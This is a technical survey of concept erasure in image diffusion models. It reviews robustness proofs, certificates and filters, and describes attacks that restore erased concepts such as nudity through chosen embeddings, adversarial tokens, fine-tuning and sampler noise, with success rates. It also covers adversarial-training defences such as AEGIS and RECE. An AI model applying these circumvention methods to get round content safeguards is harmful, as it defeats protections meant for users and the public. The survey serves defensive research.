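Computing a whole network's exact Lipschitz constant is too hard, so researchers usually combine bounds for its layers, and the result can be enormous. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models while limiting the constant. A model with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. If an image generator had a bound that large, testing one embedding would determine the probability to within one percentage point only for embeddings less than 10^−266 away from it.

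The true constant is probably far smaller, but a proof can only use a bound that someone has established. On one large batch of text, the biggest activation was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the ordinary one, so the constrained network operates far from its theoretical worst case. Constraining the constant can also make small networks more robust to attack. Newhouse and colleagues trained two image classifiers to the same 45% accuracy, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack.

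An image generator adds two difficulties. It runs its network many times, so if each of 50 steps can double a small difference, the whole process can magnify it by 2^50, or about 10^15. There are also too many test points to check. In a space of 59,136 dimensions, halving the spacing of a grid multiplies the number of points by 2^59,136.

### Adding noise on purpose

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without knowing anything about the network's own smoothness. It was developed for image classifiers, which label a picture. Instead of classifying the picture once, the program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, classifies each and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the label can't change as long as the adversary moves the picture by less than

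R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the size of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The theorem applies to any classifier. They also proved that no larger radius is possible if one knows only the two probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues cite a more general version that applies directly to probabilities, and from it one can work out what smoothing would give for concept removal. Suppose the program adds fresh Gaussian noise to every embedding before it generates a picture. Let p be the probability, over all the randomness, that the picture for some embedding shows the target. If an adversary shifts the embedding by a distance r, the probability is at most

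Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

If p = 0.1% at the centre, shifting the embedding by σ can raise the probability to at most 1.8%, by 2σ to 14% and by 3σ to 46%. These bounds hold for every embedding within the given distance, including the worst, as a proof against an adversary requires. Establishing p at the centre takes about 3,000 clean pictures.

The guarantee covers only embeddings close to the one tested, and a restoring input could be a string of tokens whose embedding is far from it. A larger σ extends the guarantee but destroys more of the prompt. Gaussian noise of size σ in each of 59,136 dimensions has a typical total length of 243σ, so at r = σ the model would have to make sense of embeddings that the noise had moved about 243 times as far as the adversary could. Cohen and colleagues found this trade-off tolerable for small shifts on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.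 They could certify a correct label for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3.0. A shift of 1.0 is enough to change a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

As with a filter, anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the noise out.

Another approach, formal verification, treats the network as a large system of equations. A solver then either finds an input that breaks the required property or proves that none exists. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and that even those networks needed special training that reduced what they could learn. A single early layer of Stable Diffusion's image network has 1.3 million activations, and the program runs that network at every denoising step. A solver also needs a formula for "this picture shows a horse", and the only available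 formula is another neural network. The solver would have to verify the generator and the detector together, and the resulting proof would not rule out pictures of horses that the detector fails to recognize.

### Letting the detector decide

Under the definition, anyone can already guarantee that ε is zero by running the detector on every picture before release and withholding those in which it finds the target. The guarantee holds for any prompt, embedding or starting noise, because the detector finds the target in none of the released pictures.

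How well this works in practice depends on the detector's errors and on what the program does after a rejection. Suppose the model draws a horse 99% of the time for some prompt, and the detector has the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured. If the program shows a blank whenever the detector rejects a picture, about 3% of requests yield a horse. If it redraws until the detector accepts one, about 75% of the released pictures show a horse, because the model draws so few other pictures that the missed horses outnumber them. The ideal minimal edit of the previous section behaves exactly like the redrawing filter, so it would have the same weakness. Showing a blank is safer here, but it changes the model's output more.

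Checking the prompt takes less computation than checking the picture, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can't work for every model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, messages that take little computation to encode but a fixed, much larger amount to decode. The adversary hides a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises it as an innocent prompt. The language model in the proof has enough time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request. If time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers commonly assume, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones. In a second theorem, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and a third uses a public key that the filter also has. The attacks in both theorems defeat any filter that runs in polynomial time, even one slower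 than the model.

The theorems of Ball and colleagues rule out a general proof that a fast prompt filter makes any model safe, so a proof for Stable Diffusion would have to use properties specific to that model. The theorems don't show that an ordinary image generator decodes hidden requests. Ball and colleagues built the models in their proofs to do this, and concede that the behaviour may be contrived.

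The theorem about output filters is weaker for concepts because it requires a kind of harm that the filter can't recognise. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. A horse is fairly easy to recognise, but the style of a living painter may not be. Both results concern filters outside the model, so they leave open whether an edit to the weights could do better.

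### Two claims of provable erasure

At least two papers from 2025 claim that an editing method provably erases a concept, but neither proves ε-robust removal for a network that its authors trained.

Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, starts from the cross-attention layers. Let w be the token for the concept, such as "horse", and u a neutral token, with embeddings e_w and e_u. The theorem requires that in every cross-attention layer the key and value matrices satisfy

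W_K e_w = W_K e_u and W_V e_w = W_V e_u

The image network then cannot distinguish the two tokens. Carter concludes that for any prompt containing w, the edited model generates exactly the images the original would generate with u in place of w.

This argument covers only prompts that contain the token, so it doesn't cover "a jockey at the racetrack" or any embedding that the adversary sets by hand. It also treats each token's embedding as independent of its neighbours, but CLIP computes a token's embedding from that token and all the earlier ones. In "a horse in a field", the embedding of "field" contains information about "horse", and making e_w look like e_u doesn't remove it. Carter's introduction mentions earlier work that found information about a concept in the embeddings of other tokens.

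Even if all this were repaired, the theorem would show that the edited model responds to "a jockey on a horse" with the pictures the original model would draw for "a jockey on a u". The original might well draw a horse for that prompt, and the theorem gives no ε for how often its pictures contain the target.

The trained model doesn't meet the condition in any case. Carter computes a correction to each matrix that would map e_w to the right place, then scales it by a factor between 0 and 1 to avoid overcorrecting. With a factor of 0.9, a tenth of the original difference between the tokens remains. According to Carter, the corrected model may still fail on complex prompts, so a second stage trains additional weights and merges them into the matrices. Nothing in that stage enforces the two equations. In the tests, 2% of prompts from a collection of unsafe requests still led to detected nudity,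 compared with 50% before the edit, and 5% of pictures still showed the erased artist's style. These are good results for an editing method, but they are averages over fixed prompts.

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, make a bolder claim for their method, SCORE. They let C be 1 if a prompt contains the target concept and 0 otherwise, and X be the resulting picture. They want X to have the same distribution in both cases, which makes the mutual information I(C; X), a measure of how much one can learn about C from X, zero. To do this, they train a discriminator to predict from a picture whether its prompt contained the concept, and train the generator to make that prediction fail.

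Zero mutual information doesn't imply removal. A model that draws a horse for every prompt meets that condition, because its pictures carry no information about the prompt. SCORE's training has a second term that keeps the model close to the original on neutral prompts. That term should prevent this failure, but the security theorems don't use it.

The step from ordinary prompts to adversarial ones also fails. Fu and colleagues state that if I(C; X) is zero, it stays zero for any distribution of adversarial prompts. Suppose, as a counterexample, that there are four equally likely prompts, two that name the concept and two that don't. In each pair, one prompt always produces a horse and the other always produces an empty field. Both pairs give horses half of the time, so the mutual information is zero. But an adversary who always uses the first prompt that names the concept, the one that produces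 a horse, gets a horse every time. The error in the proof is to treat an adversarial prompt as a random draw from its group.

Another theorem bounds the remaining information by the error rate e of the best possible discriminator:

I(C; X) ≤ log( 1 / (1 − 2e) )

This bound doesn't prove, as Fu and colleagues claim, that leakage vanishes as the discriminator's accuracy falls to chance, because at chance e is 0.5 and the right-hand side is infinite. For a perfect discriminator, e is 0 and the bound gives zero leakage, even though the picture reveals everything about C. The proof reverses a known inequality. A correct bound on leakage is at most 1 − 2e bits when the two kinds of prompt are equally common. That bound does vanish at chance, but it only concerns two groups of prompts on average. In a further theorem, the adversary's chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of queries,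 which can't be right, because the adversary can ignore the extra answers.

Even the results about averages depend on assumptions that real training may not meet. The convergence theorem assumes that the discriminator is optimal at every step, and the argument uses standard results on adversarial training. The method updates 5% of the weights for 8,000 steps. After this training, jailbreak prompts still succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 18.5% and 25.7% for two older methods. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is "not absolute" and that new paraphrases may still bring out traces of the concept.

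### A certificate by sampling

Mansi and colleagues propose a certificate that an auditor could compute for any edited model, but don't claim to have removed anything themselves. They describe the certificate as the first to cover a whole neighbourhood of a concept instead of a finite list of prompts. They call the exact version of the problem intractable because it would require checking a continuous set of embeddings and all the sampler's noise with a perfect detector, so they settle for a bound that holds with 99% confidence.

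The procedure takes prompts about the concept and shifts their embeddings along a direction that separates such prompts from neutral ones. One classifier checks whether each shifted embedding still carries the concept, and a second checks whether the resulting picture shows it. The certificate adds up the share of embeddings that lost the concept during the shift (conservatively counted as failures), the share of pictures in which the second classifier detected the concept, both classifiers' error rates and an allowance for sampling error.

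For violence on unedited SDXL-Turbo, the certificate totaled 73.7%. The pictures contributed only 15.8 points, lost embeddings 26.8, the two classifiers' errors 13.4 and 13.7, and the sampling allowance 4. With the other terms unchanged, a model that never produced a violent picture would still have received a certificate of 57.9%.

The paper's introduction describes the bound as holding "uniformly over the concept neighbourhood", but the formal definition bounds only the probability that the concept appears for an embedding drawn at random from a chosen distribution over the neighbourhood. This is again an average, so it would hardly change if one embedding in 10,000 restored the concept.

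The sampling allowance may also be too small. The inequality behind it requires independent samples, but Mansi and colleagues obtain their 138,156 embeddings by shifting 600 prompts about 230 times each. If the shifted versions of one prompt tend to behave alike, the effective sample size is closer to 600, and the allowance for lost embeddings should be 7.6 points instead of 0.5.

Mansi and colleagues computed certificates for 36 cases, covering six editing methods, two models and three kinds of concept. The lowest was 5.1%, for artists' styles after Unified Concept Editing on SD-Turbo, and the highest was 71.1%. In four cases, the success rate of an existing attack exceeded the certificate. The widest gap was for styles edited with a method called MACE, where the certificate was 42.7% and the attack succeeded 50.2% of the time. They explain that the successful prompts were mostly incoherent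 strings, which their chosen direction may miss. The four certificates could still be valid bounds on the average over one neighbourhood, but they cannot be valid bounds on the worst prompt, because an attack exceeded them.

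## How do erased models behave when the inputs are chosen to test them?

None of the proofs or certificates described so far covers the worst input, so the evidence on how edited models behave there comes from experiments. The simplest test is to type the concept's name, and most edited models pass it. This is weak evidence of erasure, as Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, because a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even for a nonsense string such as "asdf hjasfk". An edited model that draws something else for the prompt "dog" may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may only no longer connect the word to them.

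An edit might erase a concept in one of two ways. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disrupts how the prompt steers generation. The word "dog" no longer leads to pictures of dogs, but they remain about as likely as before if something else steers the model towards them. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of dogs less likely even without a prompt. The word still steers the model towards dogs, but the model can no longer generate them and produces something similar instead. Another route should therefore bring the concept back if the edit only causes avoidance, but not if it destroys the concept.

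### Seven methods under test

Lu and colleagues tried several such routes on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using image classifiers to detect ten objects (including churches, golf balls and French horns) and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and RECE calculate new cross-attention weights directly. RECE then repeatedly searches for embeddings that still bring the concept back and removes those. The ESD-x version of Erased Stable Diffusion fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the image network more widely. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the target less likely. STEREO combines a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning.

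The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier found the target concept, except in the last column, which gives its accuracy on unrelated concepts. The classifier found the target in 78% of the unedited model's pictures.

| Method | Concept's name | Chosen embedding | Chosen tokens | Completion from step 5 | Completion from step 10 | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
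| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

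UCE and ESD-x lost almost all of their apparent effect when the tester could set an embedding freely. RECE failed only 7.2% of the time when the tester chose tokens, but 58.2% when the tester chose an embedding. A developer who tested only text would have thought RECE was about as good as gradient ascent.

An embedding found by optimisation may itself carry information about the concept, so a successful search doesn't prove that the model had kept the concept. This objection matters for the two accounts of erasure but not for ε-robust removal, which concerns only what the model produces. The search also doesn't always succeed. It reached only 0.6% on the model erased by gradient ascent, although that model had also become much worse at drawing other things.

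For the completion test, the original model ran the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The picture is still very noisy after ten steps, but UCE turned it into the erased concept 62% of the time. STEREO, which had resisted both text-based searches, failed 3% of the time when it took over after five steps and 21% after ten. The test is useful as evidence about an adversary who supplies a noisy picture as input. It would be pointless as an attack, because anyone who can run the original model for ten steps can run it for 50. For STEREO, the noise left after ten steps seems too little to guarantee erasure against an adversary who supplies the picture.

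Lu and colleagues also hid the middle of a picture of the target concept and had each model fill the gap. The classifier found the concept in 62 to 69% of the results, but it judged the whole picture, including the part the tester supplied, so these figures are weak evidence about the edit. Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to score how well the filled area alone matched the concept's name. Scores ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the unedited model. Task Vector scored 25.9 and filled the gap with recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, despite its good results against chosen embeddings.

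The next test left the prompt unchanged and added extra random noise after each denoising step. The tester ran it several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept, so the results show whether the concept can come back more than how often it would. Even switching samplers, which ordinary users might do, had a large effect. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u almost never generated the erased concept with the standard deterministic sampler, but they did so in 13 to 20% of cases with a common stochastic one. An evaluation that uses only one sampler would miss this difference.

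There is also a proof sketch that added noise gives the edited model a nonzero probability of generating the concept. It assumes that the model still contains traces of the concept, which is most of what is in question, and that probability could be very small, such as one in a billion.

For the published version, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge whether a partly generated image contained the concept, then used it to steer the image towards the concept at each step. Paper Notes' *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a secondary summary, gives recovery rates of 46% for UCE, 6% for STEREO and 4% for gradient ascent. Adding extra noise as well raised the rates for UCE and STEREO to 76% and 20%, while gradient ascent stayed at 4%. This test changes the sampling program, not just the input, and the classifier adds its own information about what the concept looks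 like. Someone with a copy of the weights could do the same.

Finally, they applied some of the edits at increasing strength and looked at what replaced the concept. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent substitute, as expected if the prompt still guided the image but the concept was gone. ESD-x and ESD-u produced more varied images, as if the prompt no longer guided them. They concede that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, so this is at most supporting evidence.

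Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u fit this conclusion well, since they failed nearly every test. STEREO and Task Vector fit it less well, since they looked like destruction under some tests and avoidance under others. So far, the edits that came closest to robust removal have not been minimal. The three methods that best resisted chosen embeddings were also the worst at drawing unrelated concepts, at 52 to 60% compared with 70 to 75% for the rest.

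### Recovery by light fine-tuning

If an edit has removed a concept, retraining the model to draw it should be slow. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after edits with UCE and Erased Stable Diffusion. Their results are evidence about whether the concept was still stored, but they don't measure ε, because retraining changes the weights and a chosen-input adversary can't.

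The edited models were fine-tuned in two ways. One reverses the training of Erased Stable Diffusion for about 200 steps, pushing the model's noise predictions towards the concept instead of away from it. The other uses DreamBooth, which teaches an image model a new subject from a few example pictures, for 500 steps. Across ten objects, an image classifier recognised the target in 74.9% of the original model's pictures and in 0.5% after Erased Stable Diffusion. The reversed training raised this rate to 76.7%, and DreamBooth raised it to 47.0%. After UCE the rate was 11.2%, which rose to 48.8% with the reversed training and 58.3% with DreamBooth. For French horns, the rate fell from 99.75% to zero under Erased Stable Diffusion, then rose to 100% after the reversed training.

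Recovering the cassette player also took little compute, about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with the reversed training on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The cassette player was an odd object to time, because even the original model drew a recognisable one in only 6.75% of its pictures.

Quick recovery suggests that much of the concept survived the edit, but doesn't prove it, because fine-tuning can also teach a concept from scratch. DreamBooth is designed to teach a model subjects it has never seen. After UCE, it raised the score for chain saws to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77.25%. After Erased Stable Diffusion, it raised the CLIP score for Caravaggio's style to 0.971, when the original had scored 0.226. Some of that must be new learning. The reversed training looks like better evidence because it needs no example pictures. But its formula appears to take the training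 targets from the *original* model, though the text attributes the signal to the edited one. If so, the edited model may have relearned the concept from the original. A more convincing experiment would give the same fine-tuning to a model that had never learned the concept and compare how long each model took to produce it.

### Training against the worst input

The main defence is adversarial training, which puts the search for bad inputs inside the editing procedure. In simplified form, the editor looks for weights θ that solve

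min over θ of [ max over u in A of L_erase(θ, u) + λ · L_keep(θ) ]

A is the adversary's set of inputs, as before. L_erase is large when the edited model responds to input u much as the original model responded to the target concept. L_keep measures damage to everything else, and λ sets its weight.

The program alternates between the inner and outer problems. First it holds the weights fixed and searches for the input that best restores the concept. Then it holds that input fixed and updates the weights so that the input no longer restores it. The new weights are vulnerable to other inputs, so the program searches again.

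AdvUnlearn (2024) modifies Erased Stable Diffusion by putting an adversarial prompt into the training objective in place of the concept's name, according to *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) describes the same kind of two-level scheme with a retain set of extra prompts, unrelated to the target, that helps the model keep its image quality. STEREO (2025) alternates between searching for adversarial tokens and further erasure, according to *VisualErase* (2026). Receler, another method of this kind, leaves most of the model unchanged and trains small added "eraser" layers against adversarial prompts.

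If the inner search always found the true maximum, a low final loss would limit how strongly any input in A could bring the concept back, though one would still have to convert that limit into a probability that the detector finds the concept. In practice, the search takes a limited number of gradient steps and returns a fairly bad input that may not be the worst, so the loss on that input is only a lower bound on the maximum. Adversarial training reduces this lower bound, but a guarantee needs an upper bound, because the true maximum can stay high on inputs that the search never visits.

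### What AEGIS changes

Erasure is difficult partly because a concept covers more than its name. An editor who erases "vehicle" presumably wants the model to stop drawing cars, buses and small red cars too, and a user can ask for any of these in plain words without searching for an adversarial prompt. Li and colleagues measured how far an edit spreads to related words. After Erased Stable Diffusion removed "nudity", the model's noise predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but only a little for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". About 20% of ordinary test prompts still produced nudity.

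Li and colleagues blame the target that training pushes the model away from. In Erased Stable Diffusion, this target is the original model's prediction for the word "nudity". If the word lies near the edge of its cluster of related meanings, the edit may leave the rest of the cluster intact. AEGIS instead pushes away from a learned embedding, which it adjusts throughout training so that the original model's response to the embedding stays close to both the original and the edited model's responses to the concept. Li and colleagues hope this puts the embedding near the centre of the cluster. Like AdvUnlearn, AEGIS also trains on adversarial prompts.

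AEGIS also does without a retain set. It penalises the squared distance between the new weights and the old, which is a version of minimal editing by weight distance. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasure loss and g_r the gradient of this penalty. When following g_e would take the weights further from the original, AEGIS replaces it with

g_e − ω · (⟨g_e, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

where ⟨g_e, g_r⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. At ω = 1 this cancels the part of the step that would increase the distance, leaving only sideways movement. At ω = 0 it has no effect. Training starts with ω at zero, so that erasure comes first, and raises it as the two aims begin to conflict.

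Li and colleagues compared AEGIS with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often three attacks brought back nudity, along with FID, a measure of image quality. Lower is better in every column. SalUn fine-tunes weights it selects by their gradients.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.7 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.2 |
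| AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% | 19.3 |
| Receler | 65.5% | 64.8% | 20.4% | 17.3 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.3 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.6 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.4 |

AEGIS had the lowest attack rates. Of the other edits in the table, only Receler had a better FID, and the difference was slight. Three methods not in the table, including UCE, also had a better FID, but P4D succeeded against each at least 89% of the time. AEGIS's results are real progress, and they suggest that robustness can improve without an equal loss of image quality. Its learned embedding contributes most to its robustness. Without it, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 52% of the time instead of 8.5%. Removing the gradient adjustment raised the rate to 26%, while replacing the weight penalty with a retain set raised it only to 9.9%, with a slightly worse FID.

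These figures may understate how well AdvUnlearn works. Li and colleagues applied every method to the image network to make the comparison fair, but Liu and Zhang classify AdvUnlearn as a method that edits the text encoder. Editing the text encoder might work better against text chosen by an adversary, but it would do nothing against an adversary who skips the encoder and supplies an embedding directly.

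The gains were smaller for other concepts and models. For Van Gogh's style, P4D still succeeded against AEGIS 36% of the time, compared with 48% for STEREO and 58% for AdvUnlearn. For churches, it succeeded against AEGIS 28% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder and training set, the success rate for nudity was 36%, three times as high as on version 1.4. Li and colleagues suggest that concepts are more tangled together in the newer model. AEGIS still did better there than the older defences they tested, including AdvUnlearn, against which the attack succeeded 75% of the time.

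The tests also resemble the training. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk look for prompts that make the edited model's noise prediction match the original's, and the inner search in AEGIS optimises the same quantity. Good results against these attacks show that the training worked on the kind of input it used. They are weaker evidence of how the model handles noisy pictures or a different sampler, which exposed failures in methods that had done well against text attacks in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

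Li and colleagues prove a few results about AEGIS, but none of them bounds ε. They show that if the erasure loss is small, the model's prediction for the concept's name must have moved far from the original. This follows from the triangle inequality and applies to a single prompt. They also prove that training converges to a local minimum of the erasure loss or to a degenerate point, assuming the loss is convex. The loss of a deep network generally isn't convex, and even at a minimum some other prompt could still produce the concept.

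### Other recent defences

*VisualErase* criticizes RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO for basing their robustness on prompts or embeddings tied to the concept. It aims instead to redirect the visual path from noise to image, so that the concept stays absent even when no text is involved. This approach seems sensible given STEREO's results on half-finished images.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) proposes a defence that runs during generation. It uses the edited model's cross-attention to find the parts of the unfinished image that correspond to the target concept, then replaces them with fresh noise. The defence needs no retraining and leaves the rest of the image alone. But it relies on the attention layers to locate the concept, and users can run the model without it, as they can with a filter.

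The compute required is another reason to avoid adversarial training. *TEA* (2026) reports that methods that train the model often take a lot of compute and are liable to damage results on unrelated prompts, while closed-form edits remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) found much the same in its own tests on nudity, and proposes combining a low-compute edit with an adversarial editing strategy. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) offers a training-free method that widens the set of directions it removes as it finds new triggers. It also introduces a score, the harmonic mean of attack success and FID components, that stays low if either component is bad. The score only measures robustness to particular attacks, but it should discourage methods that, like SalUn, gain robustness by ruining images.

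*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) found that prompts UnlearnDiffAtk had generated against one diffusion model transferred poorly to others. A low attack success rate with reused prompts may therefore come from the change of model as much as from the edit, and the tests of the minimalist method on FLUX.1 have this weakness. In the same comparison, ConceptPrune, which switches off neurons much as the minimalist mask does, was the most robust method. That is encouraging for masking, but an adaptive test could change the ranking. The method that *Concept Acupuncturist* proposes sometimes removed the whole person from a picture, which a nudity detector would count as a success.

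### How much a failed attack is worth

A single input can refute a claim of ε-robust removal if it restores the concept reliably enough. If the adversary also chooses the noise and the sampler is deterministic, the tester needs only one image of the concept. If the noise is random, the tester must run the same input many times. An input that restores the concept in 300 of 1,000 samples with fresh noise rules out a claim of ε = 1%, but not one of ε = 50%.

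The success rates in the defence papers measure the share of starting prompts from which the attack succeeded. The figures for UnlearnDiffAtk are consistent with a test set of 142 prompts, so the 8.5% for AEGIS would be 12 successful searches. That is a strong defence by the field's usual standard, but in the worst case 12 successes are as damaging as 142, provided that the prompts they found work reliably.

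A score of zero wouldn't establish the guarantee either. Earlier defences give little reason to assume that a good score reflects the worst case. RECE seemed robust until the tester could choose embeddings, and STEREO seemed robust until the tester could supply a picture ten steps into its generation.

A defender can fairly reply that most security works without proofs. A lock that takes an hour to pick is still useful, and most people who would type "nude" into an image generator won't spend an evening optimising token strings. This argument is good when a company runs the model on its own servers. In the experiments of Mansi and colleagues, attacks limited to 100 queries never succeeded, while attacks with 10,000 often did. The company can count queries and close the account long before it reaches 10,000. If the company also keeps the weights private, an attacker can't follow the gradient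 or fine-tune the model. Cutting the attack success rate from 80% to 12% makes these defences easier.

The argument is weaker for published weights, which were a large part of the reason for editing models. Nobody can count the queries someone runs on a private computer. Once one person has found a string or embedding that works and posted it, others can use it on any copy of the same edited model without repeating the search. Attackers can also fine-tune the weights directly, which took a few minutes for the two older methods that Liu and Zhang tested.

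## Does a small edit leave the concept within reach of some input?

Attacks on edited models keep finding inputs that restore the removed concept. Three mathematical arguments, one each about embeddings, starting noise and long text prompts, suggest that small edits must leave such inputs. Each argument depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real image model.

### Undoing a linear edit

A layer with two inputs and two outputs illustrates the argument about embeddings. It is a toy, not a model of any real network. The original layer passes every vector on unchanged, and the layers after it draw the target concept only when they receive (1, 0). The edit multiplies the first coordinate by a number s between 0 and 1:

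(x, y) → (s·x, y)

The input (1, 0) now produces (s, 0), so the concept no longer appears. But the input (1/s, 0) produces (1, 0), so the later layers respond as they did before the edit. The table also includes a neighbouring concept at (0.8, 0.6).

| s | Change in weights | Restoring input | Distance from (1, 0) | Neighbour becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (1.11, 0) | 0.11 | (0.72, 0.6) |
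| 0.5 | 0.5 | (2, 0) | 1 | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | (10, 0) | 9 | (0.08, 0.6) |
| 0 | 1 | none | – | (0, 0.6) |

When the edit is smaller, the input that restores the concept is closer. Among edits of this kind, only s = 0 ensures that no input of any size can restore the concept, but it also erases the neighbouring concept's larger coordinate. Wang and colleagues found that related concepts, such as horse and donkey, also overlap in trained networks.

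A limit on the size of inputs also works. If the program refuses any vector longer than 5, the edit with s = 0.1 is safe and the edit with s = 0.9 is not. A tighter limit allows a gentler edit, but with a limit below 1 the program would refuse ordinary inputs.

The same reasoning covers any linear layer that is still invertible after the edit. If c is the target's embedding, a restoring input lies within a distance of

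‖W_old c − W_new c‖ / σ

where σ is the smallest factor by which the edited layer scales any vector. In the toy this gives 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 for the small edit and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the large one.

Some methods set s to zero. According to *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, AdaVD removes the whole component of each cross-attention value along the target's direction. The paper's own method, CARE, also removes a whole component, but it picks the direction to spare what a list of retained concepts depends on. Both intervene during generation and leave the weights unchanged.

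### The same algebra in a real method

RECE is the defence that repeatedly searches for embeddings that still bring the concept back, then erases those too. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, build it on Unified Concept Editing (UCE). For each key or value matrix, UCE finds the new matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + λ₁ · Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖² + λ₂ · ‖W − W_old‖²

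The first sum is over target embeddings c, each paired with a harmless destination c*, such as the embedding of an empty text. The second is over embeddings p of concepts to preserve. The last term penalises the distance between the new and old weights.

Take the simplest case, with one target, a destination of zero and nothing to preserve. Gong and colleagues don't work it out, but their general solution then multiplies the component along c by

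s = λ₂ / (λ₂ + ‖c‖²)

They set λ₂ to 0.1, which in the toy example gives s = 1/11 and a restoring input at (11, 0). s can't reach zero as long as λ₂ is above zero, so the term that keeps the edit small also ensures that some input can restore the concept.

If an edit sends the target to a nearby concept, such as horses to donkeys, a smaller change to the input can undo it than if the edit sends the target to zero. In the toy example, with the same λ₂, sending the target to the neighbour at (0.8, 0.6) puts the restoring input at about (1.22, −0.67), which is 0.70 from the target instead of 10. This edit also changes the weights less than sending the target to zero does (0.57 against 0.91).

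In the full solution, UCE multiplies every key and value matrix by the same square matrix, which depends only on the embeddings. That matrix is almost always invertible, so some embedding gives all the edited layers exactly the keys and values that the original layers computed for the target. This is consistent with tests by Lu and colleagues, in which chosen embeddings undid most of UCE's effect.

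RECE looks for the embedding c′ that minimises

Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ · ‖c′‖²

where the sum runs over the key and value matrices. Gong and colleagues describe the answer without the penalty as the concept's actual representation in the edited model. They added the penalty because erasing unpenalised embeddings badly damaged unrelated pictures. Their theorem says that erasing a zero vector changes nothing, and they infer that erasing a short one changes little. The formula for s gives the same picture: with λ₂ = 0.1, erasing a vector of length 0.1 multiplies its direction by 0.91, while erasing one of length 10 multiplies it by 0.001.

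However, the penalty also keeps the search from finding distant restoring inputs. In the toy example with s = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the search returns (0.91, 0) instead of (10, 0), and this input produces only 9% of the target's activation. Gong and colleagues found that c′ still produced nudity before each of the first three rounds of erasure but not after them, so they stopped there. This result doesn't rule out a restoring embedding, because each round multiplies the matrices by another invertible matrix, and the product is still invertible. In Lu and colleagues' tests, chosen embeddings restored RECE-erased concepts more than half of the time.

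RECE still improves on UCE. On a set of 4,703 prompts from real users, a detector found 646 nude body parts in the original model's pictures, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The success rate of the P4D attack fell from 80% to 65%. The whole edit took 3.4 seconds.

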